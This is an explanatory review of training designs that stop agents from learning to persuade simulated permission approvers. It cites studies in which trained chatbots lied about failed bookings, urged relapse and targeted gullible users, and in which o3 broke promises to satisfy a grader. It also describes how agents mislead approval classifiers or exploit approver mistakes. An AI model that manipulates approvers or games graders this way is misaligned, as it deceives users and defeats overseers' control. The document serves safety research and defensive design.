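# Training designs that keep persuading a simulated approver from earning reward

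## How a simulated approver can come to reward persuasion

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files and writing to people. It usually works under limits. For example, it may be able to read customer records but not change them. When a limit gets in its way, the agent can ask for more permission, and somebody says yes or no. Developers who want agents to handle this well have them practise. Because practice takes thousands of conversations, a second language model, called a simulated approver, often plays the person who decides. The agent's message to the approver is called an escalation request, and a yes is called a grant.

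Getting permission tends to make a task easier, and many training set-ups reward finishing the task. So training makes the wording that gets approval more common, whether or not the agent should have had the permission. The proposed remedies interrupt this process at different steps, and the process is short enough to write out as arithmetic.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try things and scoring the results. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual vocabulary. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, including tools, files and any simulated people. At each step the agent observes something, acts, and may receive a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each possible action after a given history. In a language model, the model's parameters determine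 the policy. Training adjusts those parameters to raise the expected return, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting a little less.

A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times. The algorithm scores each attempt, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread. Attempts above the average become more probable and attempts below it less so, regardless of why they scored well or badly. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO also gives every turn of a conversation the same credit, whether the turn asks for a missing date or repeats a failed search. A message that talked a manager into something therefore gets the same credit as the careful work that came after it.

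Dividing reward more finely among turns would probably make the problem worse. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of doing this. One, "reward-to-go", credits each turn with the discounted sum of all rewards from that turn onward. The paper describes its effect as rewarding early moves that enable later ones, and a request that wins a permission is such a move. Crediting each turn with only its immediate reward would give the request no credit, but the paper reports that this often made rewards too sparse and that training quickly collapsed.

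### A person played by a model

To build a simulated user, a developer typically writes a brief describing who the person is, what they want and what they know, then gives it to a language model, which writes that person's side of the conversation. *UserRL* offers eight practice environments of this kind, with 3,426 training tasks in total, covering skills from travel planning to tool use. Bao and colleagues observe that simulated users in both training and testing are almost always cooperative and fully informative, which real users often are not.

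Most simulated users supply information, whereas an approver changes what the agent can do next. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) presents a testbed for evaluating agents in which an agent prepares a new flight booking overnight and books only after the simulated user approves it in the morning.

Suppose an agent has to write a monthly sales report from incomplete summary files. The full customer database would help, but it also holds home addresses and payment details that the report does not need. The agent works until the gaps in the files stop it, then asks its simulated manager for access to the database. The manager replies, perhaps with a question, and the agent may argue its case before the manager grants or refuses access. The agent then completes the report, with or without the database, and hands it in. A checking program compares the figures with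 the correct ones and gives an outcome reward of 1 for a correct report and 0 otherwise. Deployed products can follow much the same sequence up to the reward. For example, OpenAI's *Auto-review* sends a coding agent's requests to a separate reviewer agent.

### Who grants and who scores

People discussing the subject often confuse the approver, which grants or refuses permissions, with the rater, which produces the score that updates the agent. In the sales example, the approver is a language model and the rater is a checking program. A grant is not itself reward, so an agent that got access to the database and then did nothing would earn 0.

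*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes reward designs for training with simulated users that range from a single task-success signal to dedicated reward models, which are separate models trained to give scores. Qian and colleagues mostly separate the simulated user from the scoring, with a language model writing the user's replies and fixed rules deciding whether the task is complete. But one of their environments is an exercise in persuasion, which has no correct answer to check, so completion there depends on whether the simulated user's attitude changes. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the assistant was rewarded for the conversation itself, based on the average rating across its turns.

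The distinction matters because fixing one role can leave the other broken. The program that checks the sales report may be accurate and still reward access that the agent gained by persuasion. An approver that no argument can sway helps little if a separate rater gives high marks for charm. The word "approval" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In permission systems it means a grant of permission. *MONA*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, uses it for a kind of reward, an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects.

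Farquhar and colleagues also divide reward hacking, undesired behaviour that earns high reward, into two kinds. A single-step reward hack is one undesired action that scores well on its own, such as a chatbot's answer that matches what the user already believes instead of what is true. A multi-step reward hack is an undesired plan that needs at least two steps working together to score well. In one of their experiments, an agent writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns to write tests that all have the same correct output, which makes them trivial to pass. These tests earn little reward without code that exploits them.

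They define a step as ending when the environment returns a reward or a response that the agent can act on. The manager's reply is such a response, so the request and the later work are separate steps, and persuading a manager to grant unneeded access is a multi-step hack. The message earns nothing when the agent sends it, but the agent needs it to do the later work that earns the extra reward. If the rater scored the conversation directly, a persuasive message could earn reward immediately. The same behaviour would then be a single-step hack, and defences against one kind of hack may not work against the other.

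### The arithmetic of an unwarranted grant

A warranted request is one that a well-informed, careful person in the approver's role would allow. Such a person would not open a database full of payment details for the sake of a sales report, so this request is unwarranted. Now put numbers on it. Without the database the agent succeeds with probability 0.4, and with it the probability is 0.9. Success pays 1. If p is the probability that the manager grants access, the expected reward is

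0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p.

An agent that does not ask has an approval probability of p = 0 and an expected reward of 0.40. The simulated manager grants a plain request with probability 0.1, which raises the expected reward to 0.45, and a persuasive request with probability 0.6, which raises it to 0.70.

The gain from persuasion is the difference between the last two figures, 0.25. In general:

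gain from persuasion = (reward value of the grant) × (change in grant probability caused by the wording).

Permission raises expected reward from 0.4 to 0.9, so the reward value of the grant is 0.5. The wording raises the probability of a grant from 0.1 to 0.6, which is also an increase of 0.5. The formula assumes that the wording affects reward only through the grant and that arguing carries no reward penalty.

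Both factors depend on the particular agent and approver. An agent that could write a correct report from the summary files with probability 0.8 would have much less to gain, 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The second factor is specific to this simulated manager, and a phrase that works on it may not work on anyone else. *LOGIGEN* (2026) uses the term "user-simulator hacking" for an agent's exploitation of patterns peculiar to its training simulator. The example's jump of 50 percentage points is also larger than the one measured in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), where instructing one AI agent to persuade another raised approval of requests built to merit rejection by about 19 points on average. A jump of that size would put the gain in the example nearer 0.095. Part of the measured effect comes from giving the persuaders more chances to get a yes. But those agents were only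 following an instruction, and training against a single approver could find wording that works far better.

The rater can deduct reward when the agent uses a permission that the task does not need. If the checking program took off more than 0.5 whenever the agent used the database, persuading the approver to grant access would lower the agent's total reward. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) does something close to this. It labels every task with how much authority is sufficient, along six dimensions such as access to secrets and breadth of effect, and penalizes only what exceeds it. In the best of three training runs, the share of test episodes in which the agent succeeded with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These labels require someone to know in advance what the agent ought to be allowed to do in each task,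 but simulated approvers are most useful where nobody has written that down.

### From a gain to a habit

An expected gain of 0.25 changes behaviour only through the training updates. In a large group of attempts at the sales report, half with plain requests and half with persuasive ones, the average score is 0.575. Persuasive attempts average 0.125 above that and plain ones 0.125 below, so on balance GRPO shifts probability toward persuasion, even though 30% of the persuasive attempts fail and lose probability and 45% of the plain ones succeed and gain it.

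*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives a general account of how training shifts the traits of a model's outputs. Let s score how strongly an output shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. The paper shows that, for any trait identifiable from the text alone, the update changes the trait's average level by the covariance of ω and s. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A trait that correlates with high reward therefore becomes more common, even if the reward function does not include it.

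Applied to the example, let s be 1 for a persuasive request and 0 for a plain one, let q be the share of persuasive requests, and suppose that an update raises or lowers each attempt's probability in proportion to how far its reward lies from the average, with η as the step size. The share of persuasive requests then changes by

η × q(1 − q) × 0.25.

The last number is the gain from persuasion. If q is zero, persuasion does not spread, because training cannot reinforce wording that the agent never tries. If the gain shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05, persuasion still spreads, but at a fifth of the speed. A partial remedy may therefore look excellent in a short training run but much less effective in a long one.

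Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. The trait they tracked rose when its correlation with reward was positive and fell when it was negative. They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from another person, rewarding only correct answers, and the equation closely tracked how far wrong hints swayed the model. Both systems were small, and neither involved requests for permission. But the toy trait was correlated with reward without causing it, whereas a persuasive request causes the extra reward by getting permission granted, so its link to reward is more dependable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops another quantitative framework for why some traits become more common in training.

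### Which factor each design changes

If the approver follows fixed rules or never reads the agent's arguments, wording can't affect the grant, so the second factor is zero. Training a simulated approver to resist persuasion shrinks the second factor by lowering the 0.6 toward 0.1. Decoupled approval acts on the first factor. The agent learns from feedback on an action sampled independently of the one it took, so the grant's reward value no longer reinforces the request that won it. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval also acts on the first factor. It updates each action only on the reward for that step, and a rater's forecast of the action's later usefulness replaces the 0.5 that the request would otherwise have earned. A fixed penalty for each request changes neither factor, since it is the same for plain and persuasive requests, but it makes not asking more attractive.

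All of these can do damage where the agent should ask for permission. Suppose the agent has to correct a customer's address but can only read the record. Its probability of success is 0 without permission to edit and 0.9 with it, and any careful manager would grant it. The simulated manager grants a plain request with probability 0.8, so an agent that asks succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

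| Case | What the agent does | Probability of a grant | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted (customer database) | Does not ask | 0 | 0.40 |
| Unwarranted (customer database) | Asks plainly | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Unwarranted (customer database) | Persuades | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Warranted (address correction) | Does not ask | 0 | 0 |
| Warranted (address correction) | Asks plainly | 0.8 | 0.72 |

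The manager in the second case still refuses one plain request in five, perhaps because the agent did not say which record it meant or why the address was wrong. If an explanation settled every doubt, the grant probability would rise from 0.8 to 1 and expected reward would rise by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. This gain is the same kind of quantity in the formula as the 0.25 that the other agent earned by talking its manager into opening the database. Neither factor depends on whether the argument was honest or the permission justified.

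Smith and colleagues define persuasion broadly enough to cover both, as supplying information, arguments or framings that another agent incorporates into its reasoning. They note that such influence is often benign or even desirable, and an approver that ignored facts would be a poor one. Training therefore needs to prevent only the persuasion that wins unwarranted grants. A design that removes every effect of wording loses up to 0.18 in the address case, and one that teaches the agent not to ask at all loses the full 0.72.

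## Evidence that training on simulated people teaches manipulation

The arithmetic implies that training will spread whatever wording wins grants. The closest experimental evidence comes from a simpler setup, in which the simulated person's opinion is itself the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to raise the ratings they got from simulated users. Within a few rounds, chatbots that had at first answered sensibly were lying to these users about failed bookings and encouraging them to go back to drugs. This is an early result, first released in November 2024, from models that are small by current standards.

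### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers built four practice environments. In therapy-talk, a user describes a problem such as gambling or violence and leans towards giving in to it. In booking-assistance, a user wants a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets, but the booking tool always fails without the user seeing it. In action-advice, a user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication, then decides and talks to the chatbot again. In political-questions, a user asks for the chatbot's opinion in language that reveals their own views. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and the chatbot never received the same one twice.

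The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already had safety training. The same model played the user who rated the replies, except in action-advice, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did. The simulated user was prompted to take the user's point of view and rate each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the simulated user gave to each. For example, a reply with a 50% chance of an 8 and a 50% chance of a 9 earned 8.5.

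In each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes good examples more probable and bad ones less probable without needing matched pairs. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising. Every chatbot reply in a labelled conversation got the same label, so training also reinforced earlier replies that led to a good rating, as GRPO would.

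Average ratings rose in all four environments:

| Environment | Rating before training | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking-assistance | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action-advice | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political-questions | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations for harm and deception, because higher ratings could simply mean better service. Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice cases. After training, problematic behaviour was far more common, and it occurred in 100% of conversations with susceptible users on the most harmful therapy topics. For example, the chatbot told a chef who had given up heroin after an overdose that taking a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea.

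In a booking-assistance task, simulated users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted an error. The chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded, to hint that the trip or show might not be worth it, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. In one conversation it confirmed a table for two at a rooftop restaurant, although the tool's error message included an instruction not to give false information. Nobody intended to reward lying, but the chatbot produced these replies through random variation in its output, and the ratings reinforced them. The same thing happened with three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model, up to 27 billion parameters.

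Some of the behaviour also carried over to tasks outside the training. A chatbot trained only on action-advice raised its rating in booking-assistance from 2.91 to 7.68 because it started lying about bookings. Transfer was inconsistent, and training on bookings had little effect on ratings in other tasks. But a developer can't assume that an agent will use persuasion only in the tasks where it learned to.

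### When one user in fifty is susceptible

Not every user would reward harmful advice, especially in therapy, where many people would value a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of the therapy-talk users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win good ratings from them. The other 98% gave good ratings for good advice. The chatbot could read notes on each user, which described the gameable users as easily led and the others as independent.

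The chatbot learned to tell them apart. It advised an independent restaurant owner with a violent temper to look for the causes of his anger. When the researchers changed only the character traits in the notes, it told the same man that his staff were weak and that he should shout at them more.

The average rating would have hidden almost all of this. Training raised gameable users' ratings from 4.30 to 6.50 and everyone else's from 6.79 to 7.14. Weighted by share of the population, gameable users added 0.04 points to the average and everyone else added 0.34, so a developer watching the average would have seen a slightly better chatbot. Training on gameable users alone lowered everyone else's ratings from 6.79 to 1.42.

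The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even when the notes did not call any user gullible. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable and the only clue was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned faster than it had with the original notes, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to identify gameable users from their next message. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

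Suppose 2% of the simulated managers in the sales-report example grant a persuasive request with probability 0.6, and the rest grant any request with probability 0.1. Averaged over all managers, the gain from persuasion is only 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, but an agent that can recognise the credulous managers still gains 0.25 with each of them. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so if each task has a fixed manager, attempts with a credulous manager show the full difference. Making most approvers sensible would mean fewer conversations reward persuasion, which would slow the agent's learning to persuade but not stop it.

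### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using public collections of better and worse answers. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when such data made up 75% of the training examples. It did, however, improve the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, where lower scores are better:

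| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Trained on therapy-talk | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Trained on therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trained on therapy-talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot in the last row was about as harmful in therapy-talk as one trained without safety data, yet it scored better than the original model on all three tests. Anyone testing the chatbot trained without safety data would have had some warning from two of its scores. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users also looked no worse than the original, because none of the tests contained the cues that triggered its harmful replies.

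The second remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations before they could serve as good examples. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a longer set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and combining versions did not always combine their advantages.

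Vetoes failed in two ways. In booking-assistance, they could stop the chatbot from falsely claiming it had made bookings, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking. One user wondered whether subtitles at a film festival would be tiring. The chatbot trained with a veto agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film before paying for a weekend pass. It didn't mention that the booking tool had failed. The veto model was shown the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, but it still missed much of this steering.

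In therapy-talk and political-questions, the veto model filtered conversations as intended, and those that passed were much less harmful than the chatbot's usual output. But the chatbot still became harmful. A likely reason is that, among replies mild enough to pass, those that leaned towards what the user wanted got better ratings, so training kept reinforcing that tendency.

A filter on permission requests could have the same weakness. Suppose it removes every request persuasive enough to have a 0.6 chance of being granted, but lets through slightly pushy requests that have a 0.3 chance. Plain requests still have a 0.1 chance, so pushiness raises the expected reward by 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.10, and training will favour it.

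A monitor that looks for stated bad intent in a chatbot's reasoning would have missed most cases of harmful advice in an experiment by Williams and colleagues. They asked a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users to write out its motives before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. In one case it reasoned that a man needed methamphetamine to keep his job. Its training had never included written reasoning, so these excuses had not been directly rewarded. However, the prompt pressed the chatbot unusually hard for its motives, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

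### How much depends on the simulation

No real users took part, and parts of the set-up were artificial. The booking tool never worked, and simulated users who took the risky action in action-advice always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues set out to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would in a real product. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real human evaluators about whether answers were correct.

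Simulated people may also be unusually easy to please. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared how real people and simulated users talked with language models. The simulated users were more sycophantic from the start and more eager for a relationship with the model, and they stayed that way however the model responded. This suggests that training on simulated users may exaggerate how well flattery works on real people. An agent can also get a lot of practice at flattery before it interacts with real people. *PRISM-X* did not study permission decisions, and a simulated manager told to be strict might behave quite differently.

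### Siding with the grader

The chatbots of 2024 learned particular tactics that won good ratings. A more general habit would be to work out what the rater rewards and do that, whatever anyone else wants. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They tested for it in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

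Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what o3 believed. They generated thousands of fictional documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, and trained copies of o3 on them. One copy learned that the automated grader preferred one style of code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. Another learned the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over those of OpenAI's leadership.

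The two authorities had to conflict, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style might assume that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Putting the claim in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models may disbelieve it or realise they are being tested.

The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents set different pairs of authorities against each other, drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whichever authority opposed it. o3's choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that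 the tendency to side with the grader rose clearly on short Python problems and on a test of broken promises. The rise was smaller and the evidence mixed on two other tests, and the researchers do not know why.

The test of broken promises is the closest to a permission problem. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs for its coding task. This time the documents were about honesty and finishing the task, and the researchers counted how often the model broke its promise:

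| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader shifted the early version by 16 percentage points and the late one by 78. The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before seeing any documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The documents may have influenced the results in other ways, since they discuss honesty at length and both sets made the early version more honest. But that would not easily explain why beliefs about the grader affected the late version so much more.

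Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, it raised the shift only from 2 to 15 points.

### From ratings to permission requests

In therapy-talk, a flattering reply earned reward immediately, which makes it a single-step reward hack. Persuading a manager to grant access is a multi-step hack, because the reward comes later and from somewhere else. The therapy-talk results show that training can teach a model to find and exploit a simulated person's weak spots, but they don't show that this also happens in the multi-step case.

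Action-advice has the structure of a multi-step hack, because the chatbot's first message influenced what the user decided to do, and that decision affected the later rating. Training taught the chatbot to leave out the risks so that more users would go ahead. But the same simulated person made the decision and gave the rating, and the conversation was only two replies long. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not significantly increase further. They attributed this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

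The o3 results concern a different part of the process. In the sales example, a checking program grades the agent, and the manager is a separate authority who may want something else. An agent that had learned to put the grader first might realise that database access would help it pass the check, and argue for access without first discovering persuasion by chance. This is an inference, since the o3 tests measured broken promises and falsified reports but not attempts to change a supervisor's mind.

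Some training rewards persuasion on purpose. PersuadeGym, the persuasion exercise in Qian and colleagues' UserRL, has 378 training tasks in which the agent can only send arguments. A developer may well want an agent to be good at persuasion for legitimate uses. But an agent that trains on PersuadeGym alongside tasks that require permission could apply the skill to those tasks too, much as the action-advice chatbot started lying about bookings.

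Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that optimizing OpenAI's coding agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". OpenAI already monitors for attempts to game the reviewer agent. In an October report, the UK AI Security Institute described a 2026 test in which a model pressured the maintainer of a software project, the person who decides which changes to accept. Neither case shows how much of the behaviour comes from training with simulated approvers.

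None of these studies, nor the one by Smith and colleagues, whose persuaders were following an instruction, trained an agent against an approver that grants permissions and then measured how persuasive its requests had become. A direct test would reward an agent only for finishing its task, then compare how often its unwarranted requests succeeded before and after training. It would also need a second group trained with the same approver on tasks where permission was useless. If requests became more persuasive only where permission helped, the cause would be that getting permission helped the agent earn reward.

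## Approvers that follow rules or do not read the agent's arguments

Persuasion can win approval only if the approver reads the agent's arguments. A developer can therefore have the approver base its decision on other information, such as what the task requires and the exact action the agent is asking to take.

### How much the approver reads

| Approver | What it reads | How the agent's wording can affect the decision |
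|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Structured fields, such as the file and the operation | Only through fields that the agent fills in |
| Classifier | The user's instructions and the proposed action | Through text inside the action, or by influencing the user |
| Reviewer | The whole conversation, including the agent's messages | Directly |
| Conversational approver | The conversation and the agent's answers to its questions | Directly, and the agent can adapt its case |

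OpenAI (2026) gives examples of fixed rules in describing how its staff use its coding agent, Codex. One rule lets Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub without asking. Others allow connections to known websites, block a site where people post text publicly, and require approval for unfamiliar sites. Software applies these rules by matching the command or web address, so Codex's explanations do not affect the result.

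A classifier can handle requests that nobody wrote a rule for, because it is a language model that judges whether the user's instructions cover the action. A reviewer receives more information, including the agent's own account of its work. The simulated manager in the sales example is a conversational approver.

Hiding the agent's prose matters because language models often can't tell when it is misleading. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on the web. The judges accepted many more failed attempts when the researchers rewrote only the agent's reasoning and left its actions unchanged. Warning the judges helped only partly.

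An agent's explanation can mislead an approver even if it isn't manipulative. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), an ordinary justification for a wrong answer lowered the rejection rate across 14 judges by 12.7 percentage points, and a deliberately persuasive one lowered it by 12.5. A filter that removed only pushy requests would miss the ordinary justifications.

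Giving a judge tools to investigate does not stop it from being swayed either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could run code and inspect an agent's work, and gave them hints about the preferred verdict. The hints turned some of Claude Opus 4.6's correct verdicts into wrong ones. In 75% of those cases, the model investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then overrode it to agree with the hint. These judges assessed finished work rather than requests for permission, but an approver that reads an agent's case faces a similar problem.

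### A rule for the sales report

The following rule covers both the sales report and the address correction:

```
function decide(task, call):
    # task: limits the developer wrote before the agent started
    # call: details that software extracted from the agent's command
    if call.resource  not in task.resources:   return REFUSE
    if call.operation not in task.operations:  return REFUSE
    if call.record    not in task.records:     return REFUSE
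    return GRANT
```

The rule decides what access to grant from the developer's list for each task and does not take the agent's message as input. For the sales report, the developer lists only the summary files, so the rule denies access to the customer database. For the address correction, the developer lists the database, the operation "edit address" and one customer's record, so the rule allows only that edit.

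A plain request and a persuasive request for the same access produce the same call, so they have the same chance of being granted and the gain from persuasion is 0.5 × 0 = 0. Training therefore gives the agent no incentive to make persuasive requests more or less often, so an agent that already had a habit of pleading would probably keep it.

The rule also does better than the simulated manager on the address correction. It reads the record from the command and always approves the edit, which raises the expected reward from 0.72 to 0.90. Ignoring the agent's wording does no harm here because the facts needed for the decision are in separate fields.

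But a rule can ignore wording and still be wrong. Suppose it grants 5% of requests for the customer database, because the developer sometimes lists the database by mistake. Asking then has an expected reward of

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425,

compared with 0.40 for not asking. Training still favours the unwarranted request, although the advantage is a tenth of the original 0.25 and no wording can increase it. An approver that granted everything would ignore wording too, and asking would then pay 0.90. Removing the incentive to ask for unwarranted access takes accuracy as well as indifference to wording.

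The harm from that 5% depends on whether the agent can learn where the mistakes are. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of the automatic checkers that score answers during training. Random errors mostly slowed learning. Wrong acceptances that a model could learn to trigger sometimes made training stall or collapse, even if they were rare at first.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment in which a checker wrongly rewarded arithmetic answers containing the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. Those checkers gave out reward directly, whereas a mistaken grant of access leads to reward only if the access helps. But if all the mistaken grants involved an old copy of the database, an agent that learned to ask for the old copy would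 earn 0.90.

### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an approval system called auto mode that never receives the agent's explanations. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users were accepting 93% of permission prompts, and people who approve so many prompts stop paying close attention. Auto mode lets the agent read files, search, and edit files inside the project without review. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

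The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Software first removes the agent's messages, its descriptions of the commands, and the commands' output. Anthropic removes the agent's messages "so the agent can't talk the classifier into making a bad call", for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It removes the output mainly because a file or web page may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

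The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage looks at the same information, reasons step by step, and can overturn the block. Anthropic tested this on real actions by its employees' agents, on real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, and on synthetic attempts to send data outside the company:

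| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The sample has only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the change's history. If an approver in the sales example missed 17% of unwarranted requests, asking would earn an average reward of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.485, however the agent phrased the request.

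Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the material its commands returned made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's framing influenced it. With only the commands as input, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested, so an approver that ignores the agent's arguments still needs information about what the user wants.

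Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported results from different tests, which do not update the figures in the table. The researchers showed 1,053 paid testers a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. A simulated manager that copied these testers would be a poor approver for training because it would grant most dangerous requests without persuasion.

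On a separate set of synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Auto mode does much worse when the user's instructions are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier version missed 81% of out-of-scope actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because agents made many changes through file edits that the classifier did not check.

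### OpenAI's Auto-review

The reviewer in OpenAI's Auto-review is a Codex agent that reads much more than Anthropic's classifier. OpenAI says it sees the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant commands and their results, and the exact request. It does not see the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can make read-only checks but rarely does. It returns a decision with a rationale, and if it refuses, Codex tells the main agent to find a materially safer approach or ask the user.

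Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal use and caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. The approval rate is high mostly because the requests were routine. In an illustrative 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the area where Codex can work freely and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Anthropic tested auto mode on real overeager actions, so those results are not comparable with the 90.3%.

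OpenAI's testers found that they could mislead the reviewer into approving some commands. Giving the agent a reason for a refusal could also have mixed effects in training. If the simulated manager said that the database held payment details the report did not need, the agent could respond by asking for only the sales columns, or by inventing a need for the payment details. A refusal without a reason would help the agent less with either response.

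Auto mode and Auto-review are deployed systems. Their results help developers decide what a training approver should read, but they do not measure what an agent learns from training against that approver.

### Limits on repeated denials

If an approver's answers vary, an agent can improve its chance of approval by repeating a request, even without a persuasive argument. If each request for the database has an independent 5% chance of being granted by mistake, ten requests have a 40% chance of producing at least one mistaken grant, and the expected reward rises from 0.425 to 0.60.

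Claude Code stops after three denials in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is available. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

In training, the limit is stronger if reaching it ends the attempt without reward. After two refusals, an agent writing the sales report can still work from the summary files and succeed with probability 0.4. If it asks a third time, it has a 5% chance of winning access and a refusal ends the attempt, so its expected reward falls to 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The best strategy is therefore to ask at most twice, for an expected reward of about 0.45.

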